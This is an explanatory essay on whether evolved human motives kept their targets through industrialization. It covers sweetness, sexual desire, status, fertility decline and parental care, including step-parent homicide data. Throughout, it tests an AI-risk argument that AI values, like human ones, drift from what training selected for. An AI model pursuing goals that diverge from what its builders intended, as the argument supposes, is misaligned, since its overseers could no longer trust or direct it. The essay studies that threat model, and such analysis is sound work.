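# Evolved human motivations that lasted through industrial modernity

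## The claim that evolved values come loose, and three ways to test it

Parental love, attachment to relatives, the pursuit of status and a sense of fairness appear in every kind of human society. Researchers trace their origins to natural selection acting on people who, for most of the history of the species, lived in small foraging groups. These groups had no cities, firms or states, and factories are only about 250 years old. The same motivations still drive people who work for wages, pay taxes that benefit strangers and raise one or two children in an apartment.

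A drive is a motivation with an evolved basis that makes some outcome feel worth pursuing for its own sake. Its ancestral environment is the set of conditions under which selection shaped it. Biologists speak of evolutionary mismatch when a trait meets different conditions and harms its bearer or leaves its bearer with fewer descendants. Overeating is the usual example. Drives that kept working under new conditions matter too, partly because of an argument about artificial intelligence (AI) that uses human evolution as its main precedent. According to this argument, selection shaped human values, human abilities then transformed the world, and the values came loose from whatever they had served. Whether that happened depends on the drive and on what "came loose" means.

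### How selection shapes a motive

Natural selection works on any trait that varies, passes from parent to child and affects how many offspring survive. This includes appetites and attachments as well as physical traits like teeth. If the foragers who most enjoyed fatty food survived more winters, and their children inherited the enjoyment, the enjoyment spread whether or not anyone knew why.

Counting only a person's own children misses the copies of their genes that relatives carry. In the 1960s, the biologist W. D. Hamilton accounted for these by defining inclusive fitness as the reproductive success an individual adds through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through its relatives. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) quotes Hamilton's weights as one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings and one-eighth for cousins. The weights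 measure sharing only in the part of the genome where people differ, so a full sister counts as one-half even though most of her DNA also matches a stranger's.

If an act reduces the actor's offspring by *c* and increases a relative's by *b*, its effect on inclusive fitness is −*c* + *br*, where *r* is their relatedness. Selection favours the act when *br* is larger than *c*. Giving up one child so that a sister can raise three more changes inclusive fitness by −1 + 3 × ½, a gain of one-half. For a cousin, the change is −1 + 3 × ⅛, a loss of five-eighths.

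Hamilton's definition also subtracts the offspring that an animal raises only because others helped. A bird that helps at its parents' nest gets credit for the chicks it helped to raise, in proportion to relatedness. If that bird later breeds and has helpers, the extra chicks raised with their help are credited to them instead, since otherwise the same chick would count twice. Biologists still argue about this subtraction. Fromhage and Jennions think it removes so many social effects that inclusive fitness cannot explain how organisms behave, and they have proposed a replacement. Wild and West reply that it removes only the social effects that depart from the population's average, and that the original concept still holds.

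According to Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, most biologists interested in design agree that selection leads organisms to act "as if" they were maximizing inclusive fitness. This is an approximation, and other quantities predict changes in gene frequency across a wider range of models. The words "as if" describe how behaviour looks to a biologist and leave open what, if anything, the animal is trying to achieve.

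### Hunger, and what a hungry person wants

Ernst Mayr, another biologist, distinguished two kinds of cause that people easily confuse. A proximate cause is the mechanism that produces a behaviour in the moment, and an ultimate cause is the reason selection favoured that mechanism. *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway* applies the distinction to eating, where cravings, metabolism and the sight of food are all proximate causes.

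Biologists know a good deal about how hunger works. AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus named after a protein they make, respond to hormones that reflect the body's energy stores. One of these hormones is leptin, which fat cells secrete. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* explains that leptin quiets the AgRP neurons, so the animal looks for food less. *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* reports that experimentally activating these neurons triggers feeding, while silencing or destroying them leaves an animal that barely eats. If experimenters activate them when no food is available, the animal finds the state unpleasant. It will also perform actions it has learned will produce food.

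This circuit registers an energy deficit and makes it feel bad, so a hungry person wants food. The ultimate cause of hunger is that animals with such a circuit left more descendants than animals without one, but nothing in the circuit represents children, grandchildren or nephews.

*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses why selection built separate wants of this kind, with no wish for fitness behind them. Yudkowsky starts from the fact that brains learned from rewards long before any could reason about distant consequences. An animal cannot work out that sugar eaten in the fall becomes fat, that the fat lasts through winter, and that survivors mate in spring, but it can learn to repeat what tasted good. So selection attached rewards to events that soon followed behaviour and tended eventually to lead to offspring. When human ancestors later became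 able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. Yudkowsky grants that an animal that knew the facts and wanted only descendants is possible in principle, but selection could not produce one because it modifies existing machinery a little at a time and cannot redesign it from scratch. Our ancestors also could not have wanted inclusive fitness itself, since nobody had the concept before the twentieth century.

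The outcome is a collection of motives. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* distinguishes fifteen kinds of end state that evolved motives aim at, from eating nutritious food to having others recognize one's status, and proposes a separate mental "engine" for each. The exact number depends on how one divides them, but it matters more that there are several, each with its own trigger and its own satisfaction, because changes in the world may then affect them differently.

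### The argument of 2022

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In 2022 he used human evolution as a central example in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from AI far more capable than people. He argues that selection worked on human ancestors with a single simple criterion, inclusive fitness, but produced minds that did not have it as a goal. The difference stayed hidden for a long time, even after people began farming, because eating, having sex and looking after children still led to descendants. Then technology, including contraception, arrived "in one very fast burst" by the standards of selection. People also began to reflect on themselves more and to absorb more from their culture, and many assumptions that had tied human wants to fitness failed at about the same time.

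Yudkowsky thinks that abilities and goals behave differently under such a change because the world corrects false beliefs but does not correct goals in the same way. A hunter with a false belief about deer fails to catch any, and a mind that is good at forming true beliefs will be good at it in new places too. A goal that agrees with fitness under every condition met so far, but departs from it under conditions nobody has met yet, is not selected against until those conditions arrive. He writes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." To generalize is to keep working in conditions unlike those in which a trait was formed. Alignment, in this literature, is agreement between what a mind pursues and what the process that produced it was selecting for, or what its builders intended.

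In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022), MIRI's president, told the same story using apes as the example. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they could not do these things for the sake of fitness because they cannot think about fitness. Their human descendants can think about it, but they do not start acting for its sake. They invent condoms, and they resist anyone who proposes to replace the pleasure of a good meal with a calculation. Soares adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but none of them seem eager to swap their enjoyment of food for explicit reasoning about descendants.

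People made the new conditions themselves. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who reviews both texts in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, calls this a "self-generated distribution shift". Video games, ice cream and hormonal birth control became available because people were capable enough to invent them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect the problem to grow with ability, because a more capable mind has more ways of getting what it wants, and more of those ways bypass whatever the want once led to.

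In 2025 the two men restated the argument in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains the argument using sugar. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection worked through taste, favouring people who enjoyed sweetness. Their descendants then manufactured sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy.

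### Two claims that travel together

The argument's claim about fitness is that humans do not pursue inclusive fitness itself. Its broader claim, about drift, is that evolved values in general stop serving their original functions once their bearers' abilities have changed the environment. A reader can accept the claim about fitness and still doubt the one about drift.

Soares (2022) drew a similar distinction later that year in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, after people had objected to him that parents obviously love their children. He hopes the claim about fitness is uncontroversial, and supports it with offers that a real fitness maximizer would accept. For example, almost nobody would agree to die now so that an entity made of their atoms could spread their genes as effectively as those atoms allow. A commenter on the essay points out that Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who pioneered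 evolutionary psychology in the late 1980s, had already rejected fitness maximization as a description of how people decide. They proposed instead a set of specialized adaptations that each track something narrower.

Parental love, however strong, is not evidence against the claim about fitness. A mother who would die for her son is driven by care for him, and Soares is right that her devotion is consistent with indifference to gene counts. He also asks whether you would stop caring about your children if they could move their minds onto silicon and leave their genomes behind. He thinks most parents would still care, and concludes that love and fitness are "liable to drift apart" as life moves further from the savanna.

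In that example, the love is still for the child, but it is no longer linked to passing on genes. The case therefore supports the claim about fitness but, if anything, fits poorly with the claim about drift, at least if drift means that a value is no longer directed at its own object. The book's online supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, is ambiguous in the same way when it calls friendship "a distant echo of our need for allies in a tribal setting". That could mean a feeling still directed at people who would stand by one in trouble, or a feeling now directed at anything with a friendly manner, and only the second is a value coming loose.

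The claim about drift is therefore the one that lasting drives can embarrass. It describes a tendency, so a single counterexample would dent it without refuting it. Several important drives that held on to their objects through industrialization would do more damage. (Some critics reject the framing from the start: Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, denies that fitness was ever a target.)

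### Three tests, and a sweet tooth

Whether a drive has come loose is three separate questions, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones. Separating them requires two more terms. The target of a drive is the kind of thing selection shaped it to pick out, such as one's own child. A cue is a perceptible sign that triggers the drive, such as growing up in the same household, which can mark someone as a sibling. Brains can't detect targets directly, so they have to rely on cues.

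A drive passes the persistence test if it is still present and strong in modern people. It passes the target test if it is still directed at the kind of thing it evolved to pick out. It passes the fitness test if acting on it still increases the number of a person's descendants.

The taste for sweetness passes the persistence test because people still like sweet things, which is why manufacturers put sucralose in diet soda. When someone drinks that soda, the drive fails the target test, because its target was energy-rich food and the soda provides sweetness without the energy. It also fails the fitness test. Finding honey in a lean season might have helped a forager keep a child alive, but drinking a diet soda doesn't help anyone leave more descendants.

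When the same person eats an apple, the drive leads to real food, as it did for foragers, so on this occasion it passes the target test. It still fails the fitness test wherever food is plentiful, because one more apple makes no difference to how many children survive. How well a drive does on the target test therefore usually depends on how often it reaches its target in a person's actual life. It can miss by responding to things that only carry the cue, or by failing to respond to the real thing when the cue is missing.

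Condoms and sucralose get different results on these tests, though the argument treats them as the same sort of evidence. A couple who use a condom still desire the kind of partner that sexual desire evolved to pick out, so their desire passes the target test but fails the fitness test. The taste for sucralose fails both. Contraception and falling birth rates are good evidence for the claim about fitness, but a drive that keeps its object has not drifted in the sense that the target test measures, even if it produces fewer descendants.

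Unlike the other two tests, the target test depends on how one describes the target, and almost any drive can pass if the description is loose enough. Sugared soda, for example, passes if the target of sweet taste is "energy" but fails if it is "nourishing food". *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, an essay on the drive for status, raises this objection to its own thesis, suggesting that status-seeking may only seem to have kept its target because observers are "drawing the target around where the arrow landed".

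The remedy is to identify the drive's target before looking at modern behaviour, using evidence about what the drive did for foragers and, where possible, for related species. It also helps to distinguish function from benefit, as *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* does. A trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it, and a benefit is any other good it does. For example, hunger brings families together at the dinner table, but this is a benefit, so eating alone still fulfils hunger's function.

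### Ten generations

Factory industry began to spread in Britain in the late eighteenth century, about 250 years ago, or ten generations at 25 years each. Most of the world has been industrial for less time. Yudkowsky puts the history of modern humans at roughly 50,000 years, or two thousand generations, so factory industry covers only the last half of one percent of it.

Selection can do little in that time. In the simplest model, a gene variant that gives its carriers a 1% advantage in reproduction increases the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1% each generation. A variant that starts in half the population would reach about 52.5% after ten generations, and about 98% after four hundred, the number of generations since farming began.

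Traits that many genes influence can change faster, because selection can act on existing variation in many genes at once. Suppose that 30% of the variation in the strength of some drive is heritable, and that the people who become parents average a tenth of a standard deviation above their generation's average. The breeder's equation then gives a shift of 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or 0.3 over ten generations. That would noticeably change the average strength of the drive but come nowhere near eliminating it.

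Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in terms of information. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the book's online supplement, says that selection on human ancestors could add only "a handful" of bits to the genome per generation. Ten generations could therefore add only a few dozen bits to a genome that holds about six billion (750 megabytes).

So it is no surprise when a drive passes the persistence test. Modern people carry nearly the same genes as the last people to live before industry, and those genes still produce nearly the same drives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and their argument depends on it, since people who had lost their appetite for sweetness would not seek out sucralose. The persistence test still has some use, because genes produce a drive only in combination with upbringing, and a culture could in principle suppress one within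 a single generation. When a drive persists, we learn that it is robust to schooling and city life, but this falls well short of refuting their argument.

The target test is the most important of the three because genetic inertia doesn't help a drive pass it. Slow genetic change preserves the response to a cue, but not the link between the cue and its target. When chemists made sucralose, they separated sweetness from energy without changing anyone's genes. If a drive still reaches its target after ten generations of factories, cities and contraception, something other than slow selection must explain it. The cue and the target may still occur together in modern life, or the drive may rely on more than one cue.

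This leaves open what would happen over a much longer period. Selection continues, and a variant that reduced its carriers' reproduction by 1% would fall from half the population to about 2% in four hundred generations. A drive that keeps failing the fitness test could eventually fail the persistence test too. *Thou Art Godshatter* speculates that a billion more years of selection might produce creatures that care only about fitness.

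## Birth rates and the break between drives and reproductive success

For most of human history, sexual desire, parental love and the pursuit of status together promoted reproductive success. Desire led to sex, which fairly often led to pregnancy. Parental love kept babies fed and guarded through the years when many children died. Status helped people find mates and gave their families better access to food. Someone with all three drives would probably have grandchildren, whether or not they had ever thought about wanting them.

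Contraception separates sex from reproduction, so a couple can act on sexual desire for decades and have no children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists one hypothesis that natural selection never shaped a psychology for choosing the best family size, because people didn't need one while sex reliably produced babies.

By itself, low child mortality increases the number of descendants because more babies grow up. But it also means that parental love can do less to improve a child's chance of survival. When hunger and infection killed many children, a parent's extra food or vigilance could decide whether a child lived. Once nearly all children survive, the same devotion goes into homework and music lessons, which add very little to the number of survivors.

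Schooling makes each child more expensive. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, children in modern economies no longer help cover the cost of raising them, relatives who could help are more scattered, and skilled work takes years of education. Fewer children also die of causes parents can't prevent, so parents can be more confident that what they invest in a child won't be lost. Parents also spend their own early adulthood in school and training, and *Current global status of male reproductive health* lists the wait for a secure career among the causes of smaller families.

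### Fertility since the 1950s

Demographers usually measure births with the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates applied throughout her life. The Center for Retirement Research explains that the rate is the sum of the average births per woman in that year at each age from 15 to 44. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration.

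The world's fertility rate was over five births per woman in the 1960s and around 2.25 in 2023, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*, and more than two-thirds of people now live in countries below replacement. The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate in *Terra Incognita* that humanity has probably now fallen below replacement too, which no war or pandemic had ever caused. The United Nations' central projection is that this will happen in about two decades. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, the world's population would peak at about 9 billion around 2056 if the economists are right, or at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s if the UN is.

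Fertility rates have fallen by at least 40% since 1955 in all six countries that the Center for Retirement Research compared across North America, Europe and East Asia. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the US rate has reached a record low of 1.6 births per woman. The EU rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since its series began in 2001, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026). Mexico's rate fell faster than either. It was about seven in 1970, two in 2014 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*.

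Some of the recent decline in birth rates is due to women having children later. Mann (2026) reports in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* that American women over 30 are having more children while women in their 20s are having fewer. Postponement lowers the yearly rate even if women end up with the same number of children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound when the postponement ends.

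Their model covers birth rates in 236 countries since 1950. It separates a trend that all countries share from trends specific to each one, and 219 of the country-specific trends now point downward, with none levelling off. The fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, so wealth alone can't explain it. They suggest, speculatively, that a society of large organizations and formal credentials makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Small changes in people's decisions would then be enough to produce the fall. If half of all women stop one child earlier than they would have, a rate of 1.8 children per woman falls to 1.3.

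### Rank and offspring

To learn whether a particular drive still increases reproductive success, researchers have to compare people within the same society, because a drive can still do so while the average birth rate falls. For example, if everyone has fewer children but high-ranking people still have more than their neighbours, pursuing rank still leads to more descendants.

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) pooled 288 results from 46 studies. The studies measured men's status by strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and compared it with outcomes such as number of wives, births and surviving children. The overall correlation was 0.19, so status accounted for less than 4% of the variation in these outcomes. Von Rueden and Jaeggi also tested whether status mattered less among foragers, who tend to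 be more egalitarian, but the correlation was 0.18 for both foragers and farmers with ploughs. It was 0.29 for herders, based on only 15 results. Among males of other primate species, the correlation between rank and mating success was 0.80.

The link between rank and reproduction is probably older than farming, but in humans it is weak. It worked mainly through mating and births. High status was associated with lower child mortality only in societies where men could have several wives, and even there the correlation was only 0.08.

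Early evidence suggested that the link between social and reproductive success had reversed in industrial societies. Daniel Vining's *Social versus reproductive success* (1986) reviewed data from modern urban populations and found that people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children, except among those who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. Vining called this pattern the central problem for sociobiology, which assumed that people use favourable conditions to spread their genes.

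The result differs for men and women. Nettle and Pollet (2008), in *Natural selection on male wealth in humans*, used a long-running British study and found that men with higher incomes had more children, mostly because fewer of them were childless. Women with higher personal incomes had fewer children, but having children may have lowered women's incomes, since motherhood often interrupts a career. Nettle and Pollet also compared Britain with seven other societies and found that selection on male wealth was weakest in the industrial countries and strongest in subsistence societies where many men had several wives. Even the weakest selection they found was at least as strong as the selection biologists have measured in the field in other species.

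Swedish registers show a similar pattern for men. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* used test scores from military conscription and compared brothers, which removes many differences between families. Men in the lowest group had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest group had 0.14 more, so most of the difference is at the bottom of the scale. These results go against Vining's inverse relationship, although cognitive ability isn't the same as rank.

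The pattern for women may be changing. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect people with more education and income to have more children than others in the same country, because births have fallen most among poorer and less educated women. Pursuing status therefore still increases reproductive success for many modern men, though weakly, while its effect for women depends more on time and place.

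### What small families gained in Sweden

Parents who have few children so that each one does better might still have more descendants after a few generations than parents of large families, because richer children could have more children of their own. Several theoretical models support this. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed instead that people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to limit their families for the sake of both, because wealth and status once predicted which children would survive and reproduce. On this account, now that nearly all children survive anyway, the old trade-off leads parents to stop having children too early to maximize their number of descendants.

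Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested these accounts on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They used national registers to follow almost all of these people and their descendants to 2009. The cohort's parents had 3.2 children on average, and the cohort itself had 1.7. For each generation, the researchers measured social success by school marks, university entrance and income, and reproductive success by survival to 16, marriage before 40 and number of children.

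People from families with one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also much more likely to enter university and had somewhat higher incomes. These benefits of a small family were largest in families that were already well off, and they extended to the great-grandchildren of the original parents, although they weakened over the generations. Parental family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the cohort, and only 0.3% two generations later.

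None of this produced more descendants. Small families and high parental position did not improve survival, marriage or fertility beyond the cohort's own generation. Sons of high-status parents had more children because fewer of them stayed childless, but this advantage disappeared in the next generation.

The researchers also estimated each cohort member's long-run fitness. They calculated how many more children each living descendant could expect at 2009 Swedish rates, weighted that number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, and added up the results. This total correlated at 0.84 with the cohort member's number of children. Some correlation is unavoidable, because people with more children start with more lines of descent. The straight-line relationship is more informative, because the line would have levelled off or turned down at the high end if large families had a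 reproductive disadvantage in later generations. The best number of children for fitness was therefore far above what people actually had.

The study covers one cohort from one part of Sweden and has no genetic data. It is also observational, so healthier or more sociable people may have had both more children and children who were more fertile. But the "fewer now, more later" account predicts a pattern that should have appeared in these records and didn't.

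Before industrialization, however, having more children may have reduced those children's own reproductive prospects. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence of this in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century church registers covering three generations of Finns. Evidence from other traditional populations is mixed.

Having fewer children can leave a couple with more grandchildren or with fewer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two couples have equal resources in a village where food is short. One couple has two children, each with an 80% chance of growing up, and those who do have three children each. This couple can expect 2 × 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 grandchildren. The other couple has four children, but only half survive, and the survivors are poor and have two children each. This couple can expect 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4.0 grandchildren, fewer than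 the couple with two children.

Now put both couples in a rich country where every child survives. Each of the two children goes on to have 1.8 children, and each of the four has 1.7. The small family has 3.6 grandchildren and the large one has 6.8. To catch up, each child in the small family would need to have 3.4 children, about twice the usual number. (This is generous to the small family, since Swedes from large families had about as many children each as Swedes from small ones.)

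Suppose also that a child in the small family has a 60% chance of going to university and a child in the large family has a 40% chance. The large family can still expect to send more children to university, 1.6 against 1.2. But parents usually worry about how each child will do rather than about the total, and by that measure having two children is better.

### The population explosion as a counterargument

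Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that all this misses the main result, which is that humans, measured by the number of copies of their genes, have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical great ape. In reply to Soares's point about condoms, he notes that people have had something like them for at least 5,000 years. In the comparison with AI, failure would mean extinction, but the growth of human intelligence led humans to multiply. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually stopped a species from reproducing, we might have found the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out.

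Commenters replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, not genes that make the population larger. One gave an example of a gene that spreads while shrinking the population. Suppose carriers always have 1% more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads, but each copy slightly reduces everyone's reproduction. If average reproduction falls from 1.0 offspring per individual to 0.9 by the time everyone carries the gene, the population then shrinks by a tenth every generation and heads towards extinction, even though selection has worked as usual.

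Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, so a gene that drives its species extinct disappears with it. That does happen, but selection within a population is usually much stronger because individuals are born and die far more often than species form and go extinct. Population size is also poor evidence about what individuals want. The human population grew quickly largely because death rates fell before birth rates did. For a while, people kept having as many children as they had when many died young, and most of those children lived. Birth rates have since fallen too, and both the UN and its critics expect the population to peak this century.

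Cannell's argument succeeds against the claim that a mismatch between drives and fitness must quickly destroy the species, but it doesn't show that people pursue reproductive success.

A broader defence leaves out genes and takes selection in its widest sense, as favouring whatever tends to keep existing. Humanity may last for a very long time and even spread to other stars, so by this standard the urges that once suited small foraging groups have served selection remarkably well. But this treats the group's survival as the goal, while selection readily favours individuals who gain at the group's expense, even if the group dies out. Survival is also useful for almost any goal, so creatures with very different values would try to survive too, and their success would be little evidence that they had kept the values selection gave them. And if lasting a long time is enough, almost anything durable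 passes, which is again the problem of choosing the standard to fit the outcome.

### Will people evolve to want more children?

Before reliable contraception, wanting children had little effect on family size, because sexual desire led to children anyway. Now it has a large effect, so people who strongly want children should leave more descendants. If that wish is partly heritable, it should become more common.

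An essay now titled *Deprecated* predicts that people who plan their lives around having children will soon be the majority. Its author later withdrew the main claim, that some people already maximize fitness, but the prediction could still be right. Commenters on Cannell's essay expected a similar shift through groups that still have large families, such as the Amish.

Selection could plausibly strengthen the wish for children, but probably not "soon". Suppose that 20% of the variation in this wish is heritable, and that parents, counted once for each child they have, average 0.3 standard deviations above their generation's mean. The breeder's equation then gives an increase of 0.06 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, an increase of one standard deviation would take about 17 generations, or more than 400 years. By comparison, Mexico's fertility rate fell by more than three-quarters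 in 53 years. Vining also thought that environmental change had shifted human traits far more than genetic change had.

Culture can spread the wish for children faster than genes can, but it can also stop spreading it. As one of Cannell's commenters pointed out, no high-fertility community has proved immune to outside influence. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think very religious societies are probably the only ones that will sustain a fertility rate of 1.8, which is still below replacement, though they allow that changes in the make-up of the population could alter the forecast.

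Even a much stronger wish for children would not be a wish for genetic fitness. Another commenter noted that fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm apparently never spent their considerable savings on surrogate mothers, as someone set on maximizing descendants would have done. *Deprecated* describes its author feeling, from her first pregnancy onward, like part of an organism that spans generations. A commenter replied that a person who cared about copies of her genes would always have cared about her cousins in the same way, though less. Because the feeling began with pregnancy, it looked more like a mother's care for her own child.

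## Parental care

Human children depend on adults for longer than the young of any other ape, and a forager's baby left alone would soon have died. Selection therefore strongly favoured adults who wanted to look after their babies. This drive is directed at one's own child, and experiments on other mammals show how some of its cues work.

### How care begins

A female rat that has never given birth usually avoids pups and sometimes attacks them. In the 1960s, the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt kept such females, and also males, with pups day after day. After about a week, most rats of both sexes began to retrieve the pups, lick them and crouch over them as a mother does.

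A rat that has just given birth does not need that week, because pregnancy has already prepared her brain. Progesterone is high for most of the pregnancy, then drops sharply towards the end as oestrogen rises. Rosenblatt and Joseph Terkel transfused blood from new mothers into virgin females, which started mothering within about a day. Birth and suckling also release the hormone oxytocin. In 1979, Cort Pedersen and Arthur Prange triggered mothering in virgin rats by injecting oxytocin into their brains.

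Hormones therefore speed up a response that contact can produce by itself. The response depends on the medial preoptic area, a small region of the hypothalamus found in both sexes. Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues (2014) identified a group of cells there that controls parenting in mice. Mothers without these cells neglected their pups. Virgin male mice normally attack pups, but when the researchers activated these cells, the males groomed the pups instead.

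Species differ in how selectively mothers bond with their young. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb within a few hours of birth and then butts other lambs away, which makes sense because lambs can soon walk and mix with others in the flock. Human babies can't wander off, so a human mother could safely bond with the baby in her arms.

Elseline Hoekzema and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of 25 women before and after their first pregnancy. Grey matter had shrunk in regions that people use to understand one another, and most of the reduction remained two years later. Women with larger reductions reported stronger attachment to their babies. The first-time fathers in the study showed no such change.

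In 1943, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, high forehead, big eyes and round cheeks make adults want to care for an infant. Melanie Glocker and colleagues (2009) tested this by altering these features in photographs of babies. Students rated the babies with exaggerated features as cuter and said they wanted more to look after them. The babies were strangers to the students, so the response applies to infants in general. Birth and daily contact must determine which infant a parent becomes attached to.

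Men's hormones also change when they become fathers. Lee Gettler and colleagues (2011) followed 624 young men in the Philippines for over four years. Single men with high testosterone were more likely to become fathers with a partner, but their testosterone then fell. Morning levels typically fell by 26% among these new fathers, compared with 12% among men who stayed single and childless. Fathers who spent at least three hours a day on childcare had lower testosterone than fathers who did none.

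A comparison in Tanzania suggests that involvement in childcare lowers men's testosterone, rather than men with lower testosterone simply choosing to do more childcare. Martin Muller and colleagues (2009) found that fathers had lower testosterone than childless men among the Hadza, foragers whose fathers spend a lot of time with their young children. They found no difference among the neighbouring Datoga, herders who leave infant care to women.

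### Adoption

If contact and infant features can start the process without pregnancy, they should also start it in someone with no genetic tie to the child. Johanna Bick, Mary Dozier and colleagues (2013) studied 41 foster mothers and their babies. In the first two months, women who produced more oxytocin after cuddling the baby showed more delight in it, and their brains responded more strongly to pictures of infants in general. Three months later, oxytocin was also linked to the brain's response to the foster baby's face. One would expect this if the women had gone from liking babies in general to loving their foster baby.

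Eyal Abraham, Ruth Feldman and colleagues (2014) scanned parents while they watched videos of themselves with their babies. The amygdala, which helps register emotional importance, responded more in mothers who were the main carers than in fathers who helped them. But in 48 gay fathers raising babies without a mother, it responded about as much as it did in the mothers. At most one man in each couple could have been the baby's genetic father.

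Adoptive parents also act on this attachment. Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell (2007) compared the money, time and attention that American couples gave to their first-graders. Adoptive couples gave at least as much as couples raising their genetic children, and where they gave more, their higher income and education explained most of the difference. However, adoptive parents are an unusual group because they wanted a child enough to apply for one and needed an agency's approval.

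In *The "Cinderella effect"*, the psychologists Daly and Wilson regard adoption by unrelated people as a recent cultural invention that did not shape human parental psychology. Traditional societies do pass children between households, but the anthropologist Joan Silk found that in Oceania the adopters were mostly relatives. A forager who held the same baby every day from its first weeks was therefore nearly always holding their own child or another relative, so there was little selection for further checks of kinship.

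The drive to care for children usually passes the target test, because most parents still raise the children they conceived. Strictly speaking, a parent who loves an unrelated adopted child is responding to the cue without the target, but only about 2% of American children are adopted, some of them by relatives or step-parents.

### Stepfathers and the killing of young children

A stepfather lives with the child but has usually missed the birth and often the first months or years. Daly and Wilson predicted that step-parents would on average feel less for the child than genetic parents do. Caring for a partner's child could help a man keep the partner, but the child would rarely have added as much to his inclusive fitness as one of his own. Killings are a useful test because the authorities learn of nearly all child deaths, while much other abuse stays hidden.

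In Canada between 1974 and 1990, genetic fathers beat 74 children under five to death. Children that age spent a total of 28.3 million years living with their genetic fathers, so the rate was 2.6 deaths per million child-years. Stepfathers beat 55 to death in only 0.17 million child-years, or 321.6 per million, a rate more than 120 times as high. Daly and Wilson also put the British ratio well above 100. Such deaths were rare even among Canadian stepfathers, at about one for every 3,100 child-years, and Daly and Wilson stress that many, perhaps most, step-parents do their stepchildren good.

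*Child homicides by stepfathers* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson, 2019) repeated the British analysis with police records for England and Wales from 2000 to 2015 and better population data. Genetic fathers had killed 176 children under five, and stepfathers had killed 50. But 1.77% of young children in two-parent families lived with a stepfather, so the rate of killings per child was about 16 times as high for stepfathers as for genetic fathers.

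The researchers then corrected the ratio for residence and age. Police often recorded a mother's boyfriend as a stepfather even if he lived elsewhere, while the population surveys counted only men who lived with the child. Excluding men who lived elsewhere reduced the ratio to 11. Stepfathers are also younger than genetic fathers on average, and young fathers of both kinds kill more often. Adjusting for age reduced the ratio to about 6.

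This last figure is uncertain because it is based on only 11 stepfathers (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.8). The researchers found no excess risk among children aged five or more who lived with the man, but that comparison included only three stepfathers.

Daly and Wilson's ratio also covers only fatal beatings, while the figure of 16 covers all killings. Beatings made up about twice as large a share of killings by stepfathers as of killings by genetic fathers, so the newer data would give a ratio of around 32 for beatings before the corrections. However, most of the difference between those shares disappears if shaking counts as beating. The earlier ratio may also really have been higher, because killings by stepfathers had fallen more steeply since the 1980s than killings by genetic fathers.

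Nobes and colleagues suggest that a father's protective bond takes about a year to form. Genetic fathers killed 111 children in the first year of life but only 22 in the second. Stepfathers killed 11 in the first year and 21 in the second, when more of them would have been new to the child. The idea fits the evidence that contact builds attachment, but they couldn't test it because the police records didn't include how long each man had known his victim.

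The length of time a step-parent has known a child does not, by itself, easily explain a pattern that Daly and Wilson report. In three studies of abusive households with both stepchildren and children of the current couple, the abuser spared the couple's own children in 10 of 10, 9 of 10 and 19 of 22 families. The stepchildren were nearly always the eldest, so the step-parent had often known them longer than the children who were spared. The same person treated the children differently, which also counts against the idea that violent people are simply more likely to become step-parents. But the samples are small, and the abuse was mostly not fatal. Contact from birth might also matter more than the length of contact.

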